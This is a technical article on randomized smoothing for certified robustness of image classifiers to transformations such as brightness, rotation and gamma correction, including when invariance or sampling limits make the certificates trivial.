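# Smoothing distributions for certified robustness to transformations, and when invariance makes the certificates trivial

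## How random transformations yield a guarantee

Randomized smoothing is a machine learning technique for proving that a limited change to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer. An ordinary classifier labels many randomly altered copies of the input, and the most frequent label becomes the answer. When one label wins by a wide margin, a short calculation gives a range of changes within which that label must still win. The technique grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. That early work added random noise to every pixel. Later researchers replaced the noise with random rotations, blurs, brightness changes or word shuffles, and obtained guarantees against those changes. The range of changes that a guarantee covers depends heavily on the probability distribution from which the random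 alterations are drawn.

If every pixel in a photograph of a car is raised by a tenth of the full brightness scale, a person still sees the same car in slightly better light. Researchers usually measure how far the picture has moved by its L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the brightened picture lies about 39 units from the original. Noise-based guarantees cover much smaller distances. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported results for distances between 0.5 and 3 on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and at a distance of 3 its method could guarantee a correct answer on only 12% of test images. The paper calculates that a distance of 1 is enough to change a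 thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255. Rotating the car by ten degrees also moves the picture a long way, since every edge lands on different pixels.

Transformations such as rotations and brightness changes can cause classifiers to make mistakes. In *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing), Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) shifted brightness at random within ±40%, and the accuracy of a strong ImageNet classifier fell from 74.4% to 21.8%. But one or two numbers usually describe the whole transformation. An attacker who may only rotate the picture chooses one angle, not 150,528 separate pixel changes. Angles form a continuum, so testing even a long list of them would prove nothing about the angles in between. Smoothing addresses this by rotating the picture by random angles and deriving a guarantee from the classifier's votes.

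### The smoothed classifier and the Gaussian radius

The ordinary model that labels the copies is the base classifier, f. Write φ(x, ε) for the input x after a transformation with parameter ε, which might be an angle or a brightness shift. The smoothing distribution is the probability distribution from which ε comes. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the label c with the largest probability P( f(φ(x, ε)) = c ).

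The top-class probability, pA, is the probability that f gives the winning label on a random copy, and pB is the same probability for the runner-up. A certificate is a proof that g keeps its label on this input for a stated range of changes. Researchers score a classifier over a test set by its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly and whose certificate covers a given size of change.

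For added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel, Cohen and colleagues proved that g keeps its label for every change whose L2 length is below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function (CDF), which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. In practice people rarely bother to estimate pB. All the other labels together have probability 1 − pA, so the runner-up cannot have more, and putting pB = 1 − pA into the formula leaves

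R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA).

With σ = 0.5, a top-class probability pA of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16. Raising σ enlarges the radius for a given pA, but heavier noise also makes the copies harder to recognize, which lowers pA. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of unaltered images, and the one with σ = 1 on only 44%. They also had to train the base classifier on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean photographs does badly on the noisy copies.

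### The worst base classifier with the same vote

A vote taken around one input gives information about the vote around another because the two clouds of random copies overlap. If an attacker moves x to x + δ, the base classifier f does not change, but the cloud moves with the input. Whatever f outputs where the old and new clouds overlap counts in both votes.

We know only that f assigns label A to at least a share pA of the old cloud. We therefore compute the smallest share of the new cloud that any classifier meeting this condition could label A. If that share is more than half, f also labels more than half of the new cloud A, so A remains the majority label.

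The worst-case classifier assigns label A to a region that holds pA of the old cloud's probability and as little of the new cloud's probability as possible. We can construct this region by sorting all points by the ratio of new density to old density, then adding points with the lowest ratio first until the region's old probability reaches pA. This greedy order is optimal by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from statistical hypothesis testing.

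With Gaussian noise the ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ. The greedy region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and its share of the new cloud comes to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. Start from pA = 0.9. After a shift of one standard deviation the worst classifier still gives A on 61% of copies, and after two only on 24%. The share crosses one half exactly where ‖δ‖ = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA), which is the radius given above.

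The radius is tight because the base classifier could be the flat-boundary one, so nobody can prove a larger radius from pA alone. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, express this reasoning as a minimum over all classifiers with at least the observed pA. They call the result a black-box certificate because it uses no information about the model's internals. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also treats the certificate as a function of the vote probability alone, whatever distribution the copies are drawn from.

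Real networks do not have the worst-case flat decision boundary, so the certificate usually understates their robustness. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found a label-changing image within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of inputs, and within twice the radius for 53%. The attack may have missed some such images, so the true percentages could be higher.

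### The general theorem

Nothing in the shopping argument needs Gaussian noise. Li and colleagues state it for any pair of parameter distributions with densities f₀ (before the change) and f₁ (after it). Define ξ(p) as follows. Sort the parameter values by the ratio f₁/f₀, collect them from the lowest ratio upwards until they hold probability p under the old distribution, and let ξ(p) be the probability of that collection under the new one. (When many values tie at the last ratio, take only as many as the budget p allows.) Then the smoothed label stays the same whenever

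ξ(pA) + ξ(1 − pB) > 1.

The winning class keeps at least ξ(pA) of the new vote, and no rival can get more than 1 − ξ(1 − pB). The condition requires the winner's minimum to exceed the rival's maximum. When pB = 1 − pA, the condition simplifies to ξ(pA) > 1/2, so the winner must keep a majority even under the worst classifier.

The uniform distribution is the simplest example. Let ε be uniform on an interval of width w, and let the attacker shift it by α. A strip of the old interval, with probability |α|/w, now lies outside the new one. The ratio of new to old density is zero on that strip, so the worst-case classifier can label it A without adding to A's probability after the shift. On the overlap the ratio is 1, so any further old probability assigned to A adds the same amount of new probability. Hence ξ(pA) = pA − |α|/w, and the certificate covers shifts up to w · (pA − 1/2), which is at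 most half the width of the interval, even when pA = 1.

The radius for Gaussian noise instead grows without limit as pA approaches 1. The table compares both with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. It uses Li and colleagues' formulas with pB = 1 − pA, and every distribution has standard deviation 1.

| pA | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
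| 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| 0.999 | 1.73 | 3.09 | 4.39 |

The order reverses as the vote becomes more lopsided. As Li and colleagues point out, the comparison assumes that the base classifier reaches the same pA under all three distributions, but an actual network may reach a higher pA under one kind of noise than another. The table therefore doesn't establish which distribution is best, but it shows how much the shape of the distribution matters when the spread is fixed.

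### Transformations that compose

This theorem compares two distributions of parameters applied to the same input, but an attacked picture, such as a rotated photograph, goes through the transformation twice, first with the attacker's parameter α and then with the random ε. To use the theorem, one has to rewrite the two steps as a single transformation of the original picture.

Composable transformations, which Li and colleagues call resolvable, allow this. For every α, there is a function γ_α on the parameters, satisfying some smoothness conditions, such that φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ_α(β)). The new distribution in the theorem is then the distribution of γ_α(ε). In the easy case of brightness, adding 0.1 to every pixel and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3 (as long as no values are clipped at white), so the parameters add and the attack shifts the smoothing distribution by α.

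Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the Gaussian result also holds for additive parameters, with the length of the parameter replacing the L2 length of the pixel change. With brightness shifts of standard deviation 0.3, certifying every shift up to 0.4 requires a pA of about 0.91. A good network can plausibly reach this. Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023), in *General Lipschitz*, report a certified accuracy of 69% on ImageNet for shifts up to 0.4 in either direction. A shift of 0.4 changes an image by an L2 distance of about 155, some fifty times the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results.

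Some vocabulary from algebra helps in sorting transformations. A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo without leaving the set. The rotations of the plane form a group: two rotations make a rotation, and turning back by the same angle undoes one. The orbit of an input is everything the group can make of it, so the orbit of a drawing of a cup under rotation is that cup at every angle. A classifier is invariant under the group if it gives the same output on the whole orbit. Invariance can come from a very simple design. A classifier that begins by subtracting the average brightness from the picture cannot notice a uniform brightness shift at all, and no such shift, however large, can change its answer. (Guarantees that hold for every size of change have a section of their own, next.)

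Many parameters multiply instead of adding. Gamma correction, a common brightness adjustment in photo software, raises every pixel value between 0 and 1 to a power γ. Doing it twice gives (x^γ)^β = x^(γβ). Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, call such changes multiplicatively composable, and they spell out how a logarithm brings them back to the additive case:

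log(γ · β) = log γ + log β.

A certificate for gamma correction comes from drawing log γ from a Gaussian, computing the usual radius R for the logarithm, and converting back to γ. With natural logarithms, σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, R is 0.64, and the certificate covers every gamma factor from about 0.53 to 1.90. Both ends are the same multiplicative distance from 1, so one nearly halves the exponent and the other nearly doubles it.

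Taking the logarithm is one case of a general result. By a classical theorem about continuous groups, every connected group with a single smooth parameter behaves like either the real line under addition or a circle, once the parameter is suitably relabeled. Gamma factors behave like the line after taking logarithms, while ideal rotations behave like a circle, where 350 degrees plus 20 degrees is 10 degrees. In both cases the attack is a shift, along the line or around the circle.

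The word "non-additive" therefore often describes little more than how the parameter is labelled. A Gaussian on log γ is a log-normal distribution on γ, and Korzh and colleagues use a log-normal for contrast, another multiplicative change. Muravev and Petiushko instead draw γ itself from a Rayleigh distribution, an asymmetric distribution on the positive numbers. On the logarithmic scale, this is still shift-based smoothing with a different shape of noise. Whether the new shape helps is a question like those the table above addresses, and it does not need a new theorem.

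Other changes resist the relabelling. Gaussian blur composes nicely, since the squared radii of two successive blurs add, but no blur undoes another blur, so the parameter can only grow and the blurs do not form a group. Brightness and contrast interact. Li and colleagues write the pair as e^k · (x + b), with k for contrast and b for brightness. Applying (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives

e^(k₁+k₂) · ( x + b₁ + e^(−k₁) · b₂ ).

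The contrast parameters add, but the second brightness shift is multiplied by a factor that depends on the first contrast change, so the result is no longer a plain shift of the contrast and brightness parameters.

Rotating an image on a pixel grid requires interpolation, so two rotations of 15 degrees do not give exactly the same image as one of 30. Gamma correction also fails to compose exactly when software rounds each colour to 8 bits. Other transformations have no workable composition rule, and *GSmooth* (2022) describes scalable certification for most of them as unexplored at the time.

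### Estimating the vote by sampling

So far we have treated pA as known. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so we estimate it by drawing randomly transformed copies of the input and counting how many the network assigns to class A. If we used this share directly, a sample that happened to overstate pA would give too large a certificate. We therefore apply the theorem to a lower bound on pA that is rarely wrong.

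The standard choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound. Suppose k out of n copies receive label A, and let α now stand for the accepted error rate. The bound is the value of p at which the probability of a count of k or more is exactly α. For any smaller p, that probability would be less than α. The bound uses the exact binomial distribution, not a large-sample approximation, so a certificate can rely on it.

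Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to guess the winning label, then draw 100,000 fresh copies to compute a lower bound on its probability, with α = 0.001. They draw fresh copies because a label chosen for being frequent in one sample tends to have a frequency there that overstates its probability. If the lower bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it returns the label and the radius. The chance that it returns a false certificate is at most 0.1%.

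The certified radius depends heavily on the number of sampled copies. Suppose 99% of copies get the winning label. With 100 copies, the lower bound on pA is only about 0.91, which gives a Gaussian radius of 1.35σ. With 100,000 copies, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ. If all n copies agree, the bound is α^(1/n). For α = 0.001, this gives a radius of 1.50σ with 100 copies, 2.46σ with 1,000 and 3.81σ with 100,000. This maximum radius, the sampling limit, applies even to a classifier that gives the same label to every possible input.

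This counting is slow; Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) proposes confidence sequences, which let the computer stop sampling once it is clear whether an input is robust at the radius of interest. He also adds a randomized version of the Clopper-Pearson interval that gives strictly stronger certificates. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) studies certification with far fewer copies. Because the Clopper-Pearson bound has no closed formula, the paper's analysis replaces it with a normal approximation. The approximation is useful for planning, but a certificate computed from it would be only approximately valid.

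Any departure from the counting rule can also break the proof. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) looks at systems that discard some noisy copies before the vote, such as those on which the model is unsure. If such a system discards nine copies out of ten and one label gets 90% of the remainder, that label holds only 9% of all the copies, and the theorem applies to the share of all copies. In one of the paper's examples, with σ = 1, the usual formula applied to the surviving votes gives a radius of 0.19, yet the label flips at a distance of 0.10. The paper's simplest fix is to keep the discarded copies in the denominator, which gives a radius of exactly 0.10 here.

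### What a certificate does not promise

A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, mainly because a certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label. It does not show that the current label is correct or that the input has not been tampered with. An adversarial example can itself be certified, and the certificate then guarantees the stability of a wrong label.

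The extreme case is a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same label, with a fixed probability of 0.75. It gets a certificate for every input but is useless. The problem shows up in certified accuracy, since this classifier scores at most 10% at any radius on a test set with ten equally common classes. But measuring certified accuracy requires the true labels, and someone running the system on new pictures sees only the predicted label and a radius.

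Whether a certificate for a received picture also covers the unseen original depends on the transformation. Suppose the certificate covers brightness shifts up to 0.4, and the attacker could not have shifted the picture by more than that. Undoing the attack is itself a brightness shift of at most 0.4, so the original lies inside the certified range and has the same smoothed label, although that label may still be wrong. The argument fails for blur because the sharp original is not a blurred version of the received picture. Fischer and colleagues make the same point about rotation with interpolation, where rotating the picture back does not quite restore it.

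The certificate covers the ideal smoothed classifier, but a deployed system estimates the vote from a finite number of copies. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit this by moving an input almost to the edge of its certified range, where the vote is nearly tied, so that the system abstains much of the time.

Cullen and colleagues go further and warn of "security theater". A user who hears the word "guarantee" may drop other precautions, and an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for adversarial examples. They accept, within limits, the reply that partial protection is better than none. Their worry is about how people present and use certificates, not about the mathematics. It seems a fair warning to anyone deploying such a system, though they argue from how certificates work and do not measure how users behave.

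They also observe that certificates for small pixel changes are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts of the whole image. Smoothing over the angle or the shift addresses this directly, but the guarantee still has limits. A certificate for rotations up to 20 degrees does not cover an attacker who rotates the picture by 5 degrees and also adds a little noise, unless the smoothing and the proof covered both changes together.

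## When the guarantee no longer depends on the size of the transformation

Most certificates hold only up to a maximum transformation size, such as a brightness shift of 0.4. Some combinations of model and noise give a constant certificate, which holds for transformations of any size and appears as a horizontal line on a plot of certified accuracy against transformation size. This can happen because the base classifier ignores the transformation, or because the random alterations cover all versions of the input so evenly that an attacker's transformation does not change the distribution of altered inputs.

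### A base classifier that ignores the transformation

The trick of subtracting a picture's average brightness has a counterpart for gamma correction. Raising every pixel value to the power γ multiplies its logarithm by γ, so a classifier that divides each pixel's logarithm by the average logarithm over the picture cancels the factor. (Pure black pixels have no logarithm and need separate treatment.)

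For such a classifier the guarantee follows from the definitions in a short derivation. Invariance means that f(φ(x, ε)) = f(x) for every ε. All random copies of x therefore get the same label, so pA = 1 and g(x) = f(x). The same reasoning applies to the attacked input:

g(φ(x, α)) = f(φ(x, α)) = f(x) = g(x).

This holds for every α and every smoothing distribution, so certified accuracy at every transformation size equals clean accuracy (the accuracy on unaltered inputs). Smoothing adds nothing here, because the smoothed classifier makes the same predictions as the base classifier but runs it thousands of times instead of once.

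The derivation requires invariance to hold for the images that software produces. If a pixel at 0.95 should rise by 0.1, an ordinary image format clips it at 1, so it rises by only 0.05 while its neighbours rise by 0.1. Subtracting the average does not remove this difference.

Schuchardt and Günnemann distinguish their work from the usual transformation-specific certification, in which the model may change its prediction under, say, rotation, and researchers certify a range of angles. Their own method starts from a model that never changes its prediction under rotation, and uses that fact to certify robustness to other perturbations, such as small movements of single points in a point cloud.

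### Noise spread evenly over a group

The other way to get a constant certificate works for any base classifier. Suppose the smoothing distribution rotates a photograph of a cup by one of the four quarter turns in the rotation group, each with probability 1/4, and the base classifier labels the upside-down version "bell" and the other three "cup". If an attacker turns the photograph by 90 degrees, smoothing still produces the same four pictures with equal probability, so the vote is still three to one for "cup".

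The same thing happens on any compact group, meaning a group on which a uniform probability distribution, called the Haar distribution, exists. For the rotations of a circle it is uniform over angles from 0 to 360 degrees, and for a finite group it gives every element equal probability. In Schuchardt and Günnemann's formulation, its defining property is that combining every element of a set with one fixed element leaves the set's probability unchanged.

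From this property we can derive the constant certificate. Let U be a uniformly random element of the group and a the attacker's transformation. A random copy of the attacked input is

U·(a·x) = (U·a)·x,

and U·a has the same distribution as U. The copies of a·x are therefore distributed exactly like the copies of x, and each label has the same probability at both inputs. Hence g(a·x) = g(x), whatever the base classifier does.

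The general theorem of Li and colleagues gives the same answer. The densities before and after the attack are equal, so their ratio is 1 everywhere, ξ(p) = p, and the condition reduces to pA > pB. Any lead for the top label therefore certifies the whole group, and sampling only has to establish which label is most likely. At an error rate of 0.001, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound rises above one half once 66 of 100 copies agree, or about 550 of 1,000, and either result certifies all rotations. The four quarter turns require no sampling because the network can label all four versions.

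Only the uniform distribution does this for every base classifier. If a distribution is not uniform, some transformation changes it. For that transformation, the convex function ξ lies strictly below p between 0 and 1, so when pA is just above one half, the worst-case classifier gives class A less than half of the new vote. Less even noise can still give constant certificates. Noise that is partly even around a circle covers every angle once pA is high enough, as shown in the section on rotating and shifting images. Uniform noise on a subgroup, such as the reorderings of a text, protects against every transformation in that subgroup, but only those.

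For the smoothed classifier to be correct, the base classifier must label the object correctly across most of its orbit. Suppose a network trained on upright photographs labels a cup correctly when it is tilted by up to 40 degrees either way, and returns "bell" at all other angles. "Cup" then gets 80/360, or 22%, of the vote, so the smoothed classifier returns "bell" for the cup at every angle, with a valid certificate for the whole circle.

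### Why noise on an endless scale runs out

Brightness shifts and the logarithms of gamma factors can take any value on the real line, which is not compact and has no uniform probability distribution. If we divide the line into intervals of length 1, a uniform distribution would give each interval the same probability, but infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity, not 1. Any noise distribution on the line, however wide, must therefore give some of these intervals less probability than others.

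A black-box certificate with pA below 1 must therefore end at a finite size. The derivation works for any continuous noise distribution on the line. Let m be its median, and let q be the value that a random parameter falls below with probability pA. Consider a base classifier that returns label A exactly when the total parameter is below q. (Such a classifier can exist as long as different parameters produce different pictures.) It has the observed top-class probability. Now let the attacker shift the input by α > q − m. A copy keeps label A only if ε < q − α, which is below the median, so fewer than half of the copies do. The label flips, and no certificate computed from pA alone can reach further than

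q − m.

For Gaussian noise, this distance is σ · Φ⁻¹(pA), the radius we already have. On a multiplicative scale, the ratio q/m replaces the difference. For Rayleigh noise, this ratio equals the upper gamma limit that Muravev and Petiushko prove.

Heavier tails move q outwards but keep it finite. For example, the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, can be scaled so that half of its values lie between −1 and 1. With pA = 0.99, the distance from median to quantile is then 31.8, compared with about 3.4 for a Gaussian with the same central half. This distance is an upper bound on how far the certificate extends, and the certificate may well end sooner.

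The total variation distance describes the same effect. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so 0 means that they are identical and 1 means that a single draw is enough to tell which one it came from. The distance between Gaussian noise and a copy shifted by one standard deviation is 0.38. For a shift of six standard deviations it is 0.997, so the base classifier's behaviour around the original input puts almost no constraint on its behaviour around the attacked one. For uniform noise on a compact group, the distance is 0 at every shift.

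On the line, the Gaussian radius is infinite only when pA = 1. Cohen and colleagues point out that this makes sense because Gaussian noise reaches every point of the space, so a label can have probability 1 only if the base classifier returns it almost everywhere. A constant certificate on the line therefore requires a base classifier that already ignores the transformation, at least along the orbit of this input. If the noise is uniform on an interval, even pA = 1 does not give a constant certificate, because smoothing never evaluates the base classifier outside the interval.

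### The accuracy limit from shared orbits

A constant certificate at an input means that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to the input's whole orbit. If the orbit contains inputs from two classes, the classifier misclassifies the inputs from at least one class. In many typefaces, a printed 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, so a classifier with an unlimited rotation guarantee on both digits must give them the same label.

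We can calculate the damage. An invariant classifier assigns one label to each orbit, and the best it can do is pick the label that covers the most data there. So

accuracy ≤ the sum, over all orbits, of the probability of the commonest label on that orbit.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) proved a version of this limit for finite groups. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, extended it to continuous groups and to data in which some members of an orbit are more likely than others. One of their examples has four inputs, in two orbits of two. The inputs in one orbit share a label, while those in the other have different labels and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. The best invariant classifier misclassifies only the less likely of these last two, so no invariant classifier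 can exceed an accuracy of 0.7.

Wang and colleagues also tested the limit on printed digits, using a network invariant to quarter turns and mirror images. If the ten digits are equally common, 6 and 9 make up 20% of the data, and an invariant classifier can get at most half of those right, which caps its accuracy at 90%. The network reached 92.5%, while an ordinary one reached 96.6%. On the digit 6, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 95% for the ordinary network. They suggest that it exceeded the cap because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. That seems plausible, since the two digits are then not quite on the same orbit.

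Accuracy under uniform rotation noise can fall below the cap. Suppose a base classifier labels every upright digit correctly, and labels a tilted 6 as "6" until it is closer to an upright 9. For both digits, the votes then split evenly between 6 and 9. The certification procedure abstains on both, so accuracy drops to 80% even if the other eight digits are all classified correctly. A finite certificate avoids this conflict. If a smoothed classifier labels both digits correctly, their certified ranges cannot overlap, so two ranges of equal size can each extend to just under 90 degrees.

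The cap also leaves out a loss of accuracy that can occur even when no two classes share an orbit. Wang and colleagues describe four labelled points in three-dimensional space that a linear classifier separates perfectly by the sign of the third coordinate. If the classifier must ignore that sign, it has to use the other two coordinates, where no straight line separates the classes, so it gets at most three of the four points right. The orbit formula still allows 100% accuracy because each orbit contains only one of the four points. It assumes that the model can learn any invariant rule, which a linear classifier can't do.

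Whether an unlimited guarantee is desirable depends on the task. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, argue that a molecule rotated by 180 degrees is still the same molecule, so a prediction that changes under the rotation is not robust, however far the atomic coordinates have moved. They argue that certifying a very large distance in the coordinates would not fix this, because the certified region would also contain different molecules that should get different predictions. They propose measuring the distance between two inputs after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. For images, they say, ignoring rotation may suit outlining cell nuclei but not reading handwritten digits, because a rotated 6 can look like a 9.

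When a model's invariance doesn't match the task, its confidence is also misleading. On an orbit that 6 and 9 share equally, an invariant model gives every rotated copy the same label, so pA is 1, but the label is right only half the time. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) studies the general form of this problem. It proves bounds on calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, and finds in experiments on real and simulated data that building the wrong symmetry into a model can widen the gap.

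### The sampling limit

On a non-compact group, the constant certificate of an invariant classifier requires pA to be exactly 1, which cannot be established from a finite number of copies. Even when all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound on pA is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted error rate. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.9931. Up to 0.69% of the distribution could therefore carry another label, and the certificate must hold even if all of it lies on the side towards which the attacker moves.

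A black-box certificate does not account for invariance, so an invariant classifier gets the same certificate as any other classifier with the same bound. Its measured curve stays flat at clean accuracy until it drops to zero at a point that depends only on n, α and the smoothing distribution. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 and 1,000 copies, an invariant classifier with a clean accuracy of 76% would show 76% for every shift up to 1.23 and 0% beyond, although its true certified accuracy is 76% for shifts of any size. Cohen and colleagues saw the same sudden drop at the end of the curves for their ordinary networks and gave the same explanation, but their curves declined gradually before that point because many images had already lost their certificates.

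The table gives the sampling limit for three distributions with α = 0.001, in standard deviations of the noise.

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on pA | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.71 | 2.46 | 3.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.73 | 3.81 | 6.28 |

Laplace noise gives the smallest certified radius with 100 copies but the largest with 1,000, even though the classifier is the same and ignores the transformation. Under Laplace noise, ten times as many copies add about 1.6 standard deviations to the radius, while under uniform noise the radius can never exceed 1.73 standard deviations. Gaussian noise lies in between, and its limit grows very slowly. A radius of five standard deviations would take about 24 million copies, all classified the same way, which is more than seven hours of computation for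 one picture at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet.

The width of the noise has an equally uninformative effect. A larger σ reduces an ordinary network's accuracy, but an invariant network gives the same label however wide the noise is. Doubling σ then doubles the sampling limit without reducing accuracy, so the experimenter can choose where the drop occurs. When the model is already invariant to a transformation, comparing smoothing distributions therefore mostly compares their sampling limits.

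Something similar can happen with networks that were not designed to be invariant. In an ImageNet experiment on gamma correction, Muravev and Petiushko drew 1,000 copies per image with α = 0.001 and reported that 63% of images were correctly classified with a certificate covering every gamma factor from 0.100 to 2.68. When all 1,000 copies are classified correctly, pA = 0.9931, and their formulas give a sampling limit of 0.0998 to 2.680, which matches the reported interval up to rounding. A single misclassified copy would have narrowed the certificate to 0.115 to 2.60, so all 1,000 copies must have been classified correctly for 63% of the images. The network is therefore very robust to gamma correction, but for those images the number of copies and the shape of the noise determine the ends of the interval, and a larger sample might have extended them.

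### Two senses of "trivial"

A constant certificate can be trivial in the sense that it can be proved without drawing any random copies. The clearest case is the classifier that subtracts average brightness, where one line of algebra proves the guarantee. This triviality is good when the task allows it, and building in the invariance, where possible, is better than smoothing over brightness.

A certificate can also be trivial in the sense that it gives no reason to prefer one smoothing distribution over another. This is true for the brightness-subtracting classifier, which any distribution certifies.

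The two senses of "trivial" often coincide, but they don't have to. Uniform noise over all rotations gives a constant certificate that is trivial in neither sense. It requires a vote over many copies and a base classifier that can handle every angle. It also depends entirely on the choice of distribution, since under any other distribution the guarantee would fail for some base classifier with a narrow majority. The certificate can be trivial in only one sense for a network that has learned from altered training pictures to ignore gamma correction. This guarantee requires training, and it still requires sampling because there is no algebraic proof that the network is invariant. But if nearly every vote is unanimous, the certificate's curve carries hardly any information about which distribution suits gamma correction.

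A simple check is to run the certification again with ten times as many copies. If the curve stays at the same height and the drop moves out to the new sampling limit, the first curve dropped because there were too few copies. If the curve falls well before the limit in both runs, the network is sensitive to the transformation, and comparing distributions can reveal something about that sensitivity.

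## Gamma correction: an asymmetric distribution for a multiplicative change

Gamma correction raises every pixel value to a power γ, which changes every value except pure black (0) and pure white (1). A mid-grey pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.71 when γ = 0.5 and 0.25 when γ = 2, so values of γ below 1 brighten a picture and values above 1 darken it. The results stay between 0 and 1, so pixels don't clip at white as they can after a brightness shift.

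Successive gamma factors multiply, so the neutral factor is 1 and the random factors must be positive. Drawing log γ from a Gaussian is one way to get them. Fischer and colleagues did the equivalent for the volume of sound recordings, using decibels, a logarithmic scale on which volume changes add. Muravev and Petiushko instead drew γ itself from a Rayleigh distribution, the distribution of the length of a two-dimensional Gaussian vector. Its density is zero at 0, rises to a single peak and then falls very quickly.

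### The Rayleigh theorem

The Rayleigh density with scale σ is

p(z) = (z/σ²) · exp( −z²/(2σ²) ) for z ≥ 0,

and the probability of a value up to z is F(z) = 1 − exp( −z²/(2σ²) ).

If the attacker applies the factor γ and smoothing then applies a random factor β, the copy has the total factor γβ. To find the worst base classifier we need the ratio of the new density to the old one, which is

γ⁻² · exp( (1 − γ⁻²) · z²/(2σ²) ).

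For a darkening attack, with γ > 1, this ratio rises steadily with z. The worst classifier therefore gives label A to all total factors below F⁻¹(pA) and to none above. After the attack, the probability of landing in that region is F( F⁻¹(pA)/γ ). The most dangerous rival holds the opposite end, the top share pB of the old distribution. The certificate stops where the two are equal, so the upper limit γ₂ solves

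F( F⁻¹(pA)/γ₂ ) + F( F⁻¹(1 − pB)/γ₂ ) = 1.

For a brightening attack the regions swap ends, and the lower limit γ₁ solves

F( F⁻¹(pB)/γ₁ ) + F( F⁻¹(1 − pA)/γ₁ ) = 1.

Muravev and Petiushko prove that the smoothed classifier keeps its label for every γ strictly between γ₁ and γ₂. Each equation has a single solution, which a computer can find by repeatedly halving an interval.

With the usual shortcut pB = 1 − pA, everything simplifies. Putting the formula for F into the expressions above, label A keeps at least

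- pA^(1/γ²) of the vote when γ < 1,
- 1 − (1 − pA)^(1/γ²) of the vote when γ > 1.

Take pA = 0.9. At γ = 0.5 the guaranteed share is 0.9⁴, or 66%. At γ = 2 it is only 44%, so the certificate has already ended. Setting each share equal to one half gives the limits in closed form:

γ₁ = √( log pA / log 0.5 ),  γ₂ = √( log(1 − pA) / log 0.5 ).

For pA = 0.9, these are 0.39 and 1.82. Within that range, an attacker could change a mid-grey pixel to any value between 0.28 and 0.76.

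The shortcut can give a much narrower interval than the full equations when the losing votes are spread over several labels. With pA = 0.6, the shortcut gives an interval of 0.86 to 1.15. If we also know that no other label gets more than 0.2, the full equations give 0.71 to 1.33, about what the shortcut gives at pA = 0.7.

A second theorem covers several factors at once, so each colour channel could, for example, have its own gamma factor. The random factors are independent Rayleigh draws with the same scale, and the certified region is no longer an interval. Its boundary depends on weighted sums of squared Rayleigh variables and has no closed form, so one has to compute it numerically.

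### The scale cancels, and a Weibull shape restores the control

The closed-form limits do not depend on the scale σ, because each limit is a quantile divided by the median, and the quantile function F⁻¹(p) = σ·√(−2 log(1 − p)) is proportional to σ. If we set the median to 1, the certificate for pA = 0.9 runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the noise.

This makes the method hard to tune. With Gaussian noise, a larger σ gives a larger certified radius but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. Changing the Rayleigh scale only multiplies all the random factors by a constant, which has the same effect as applying one fixed gamma correction to every picture before smoothing.

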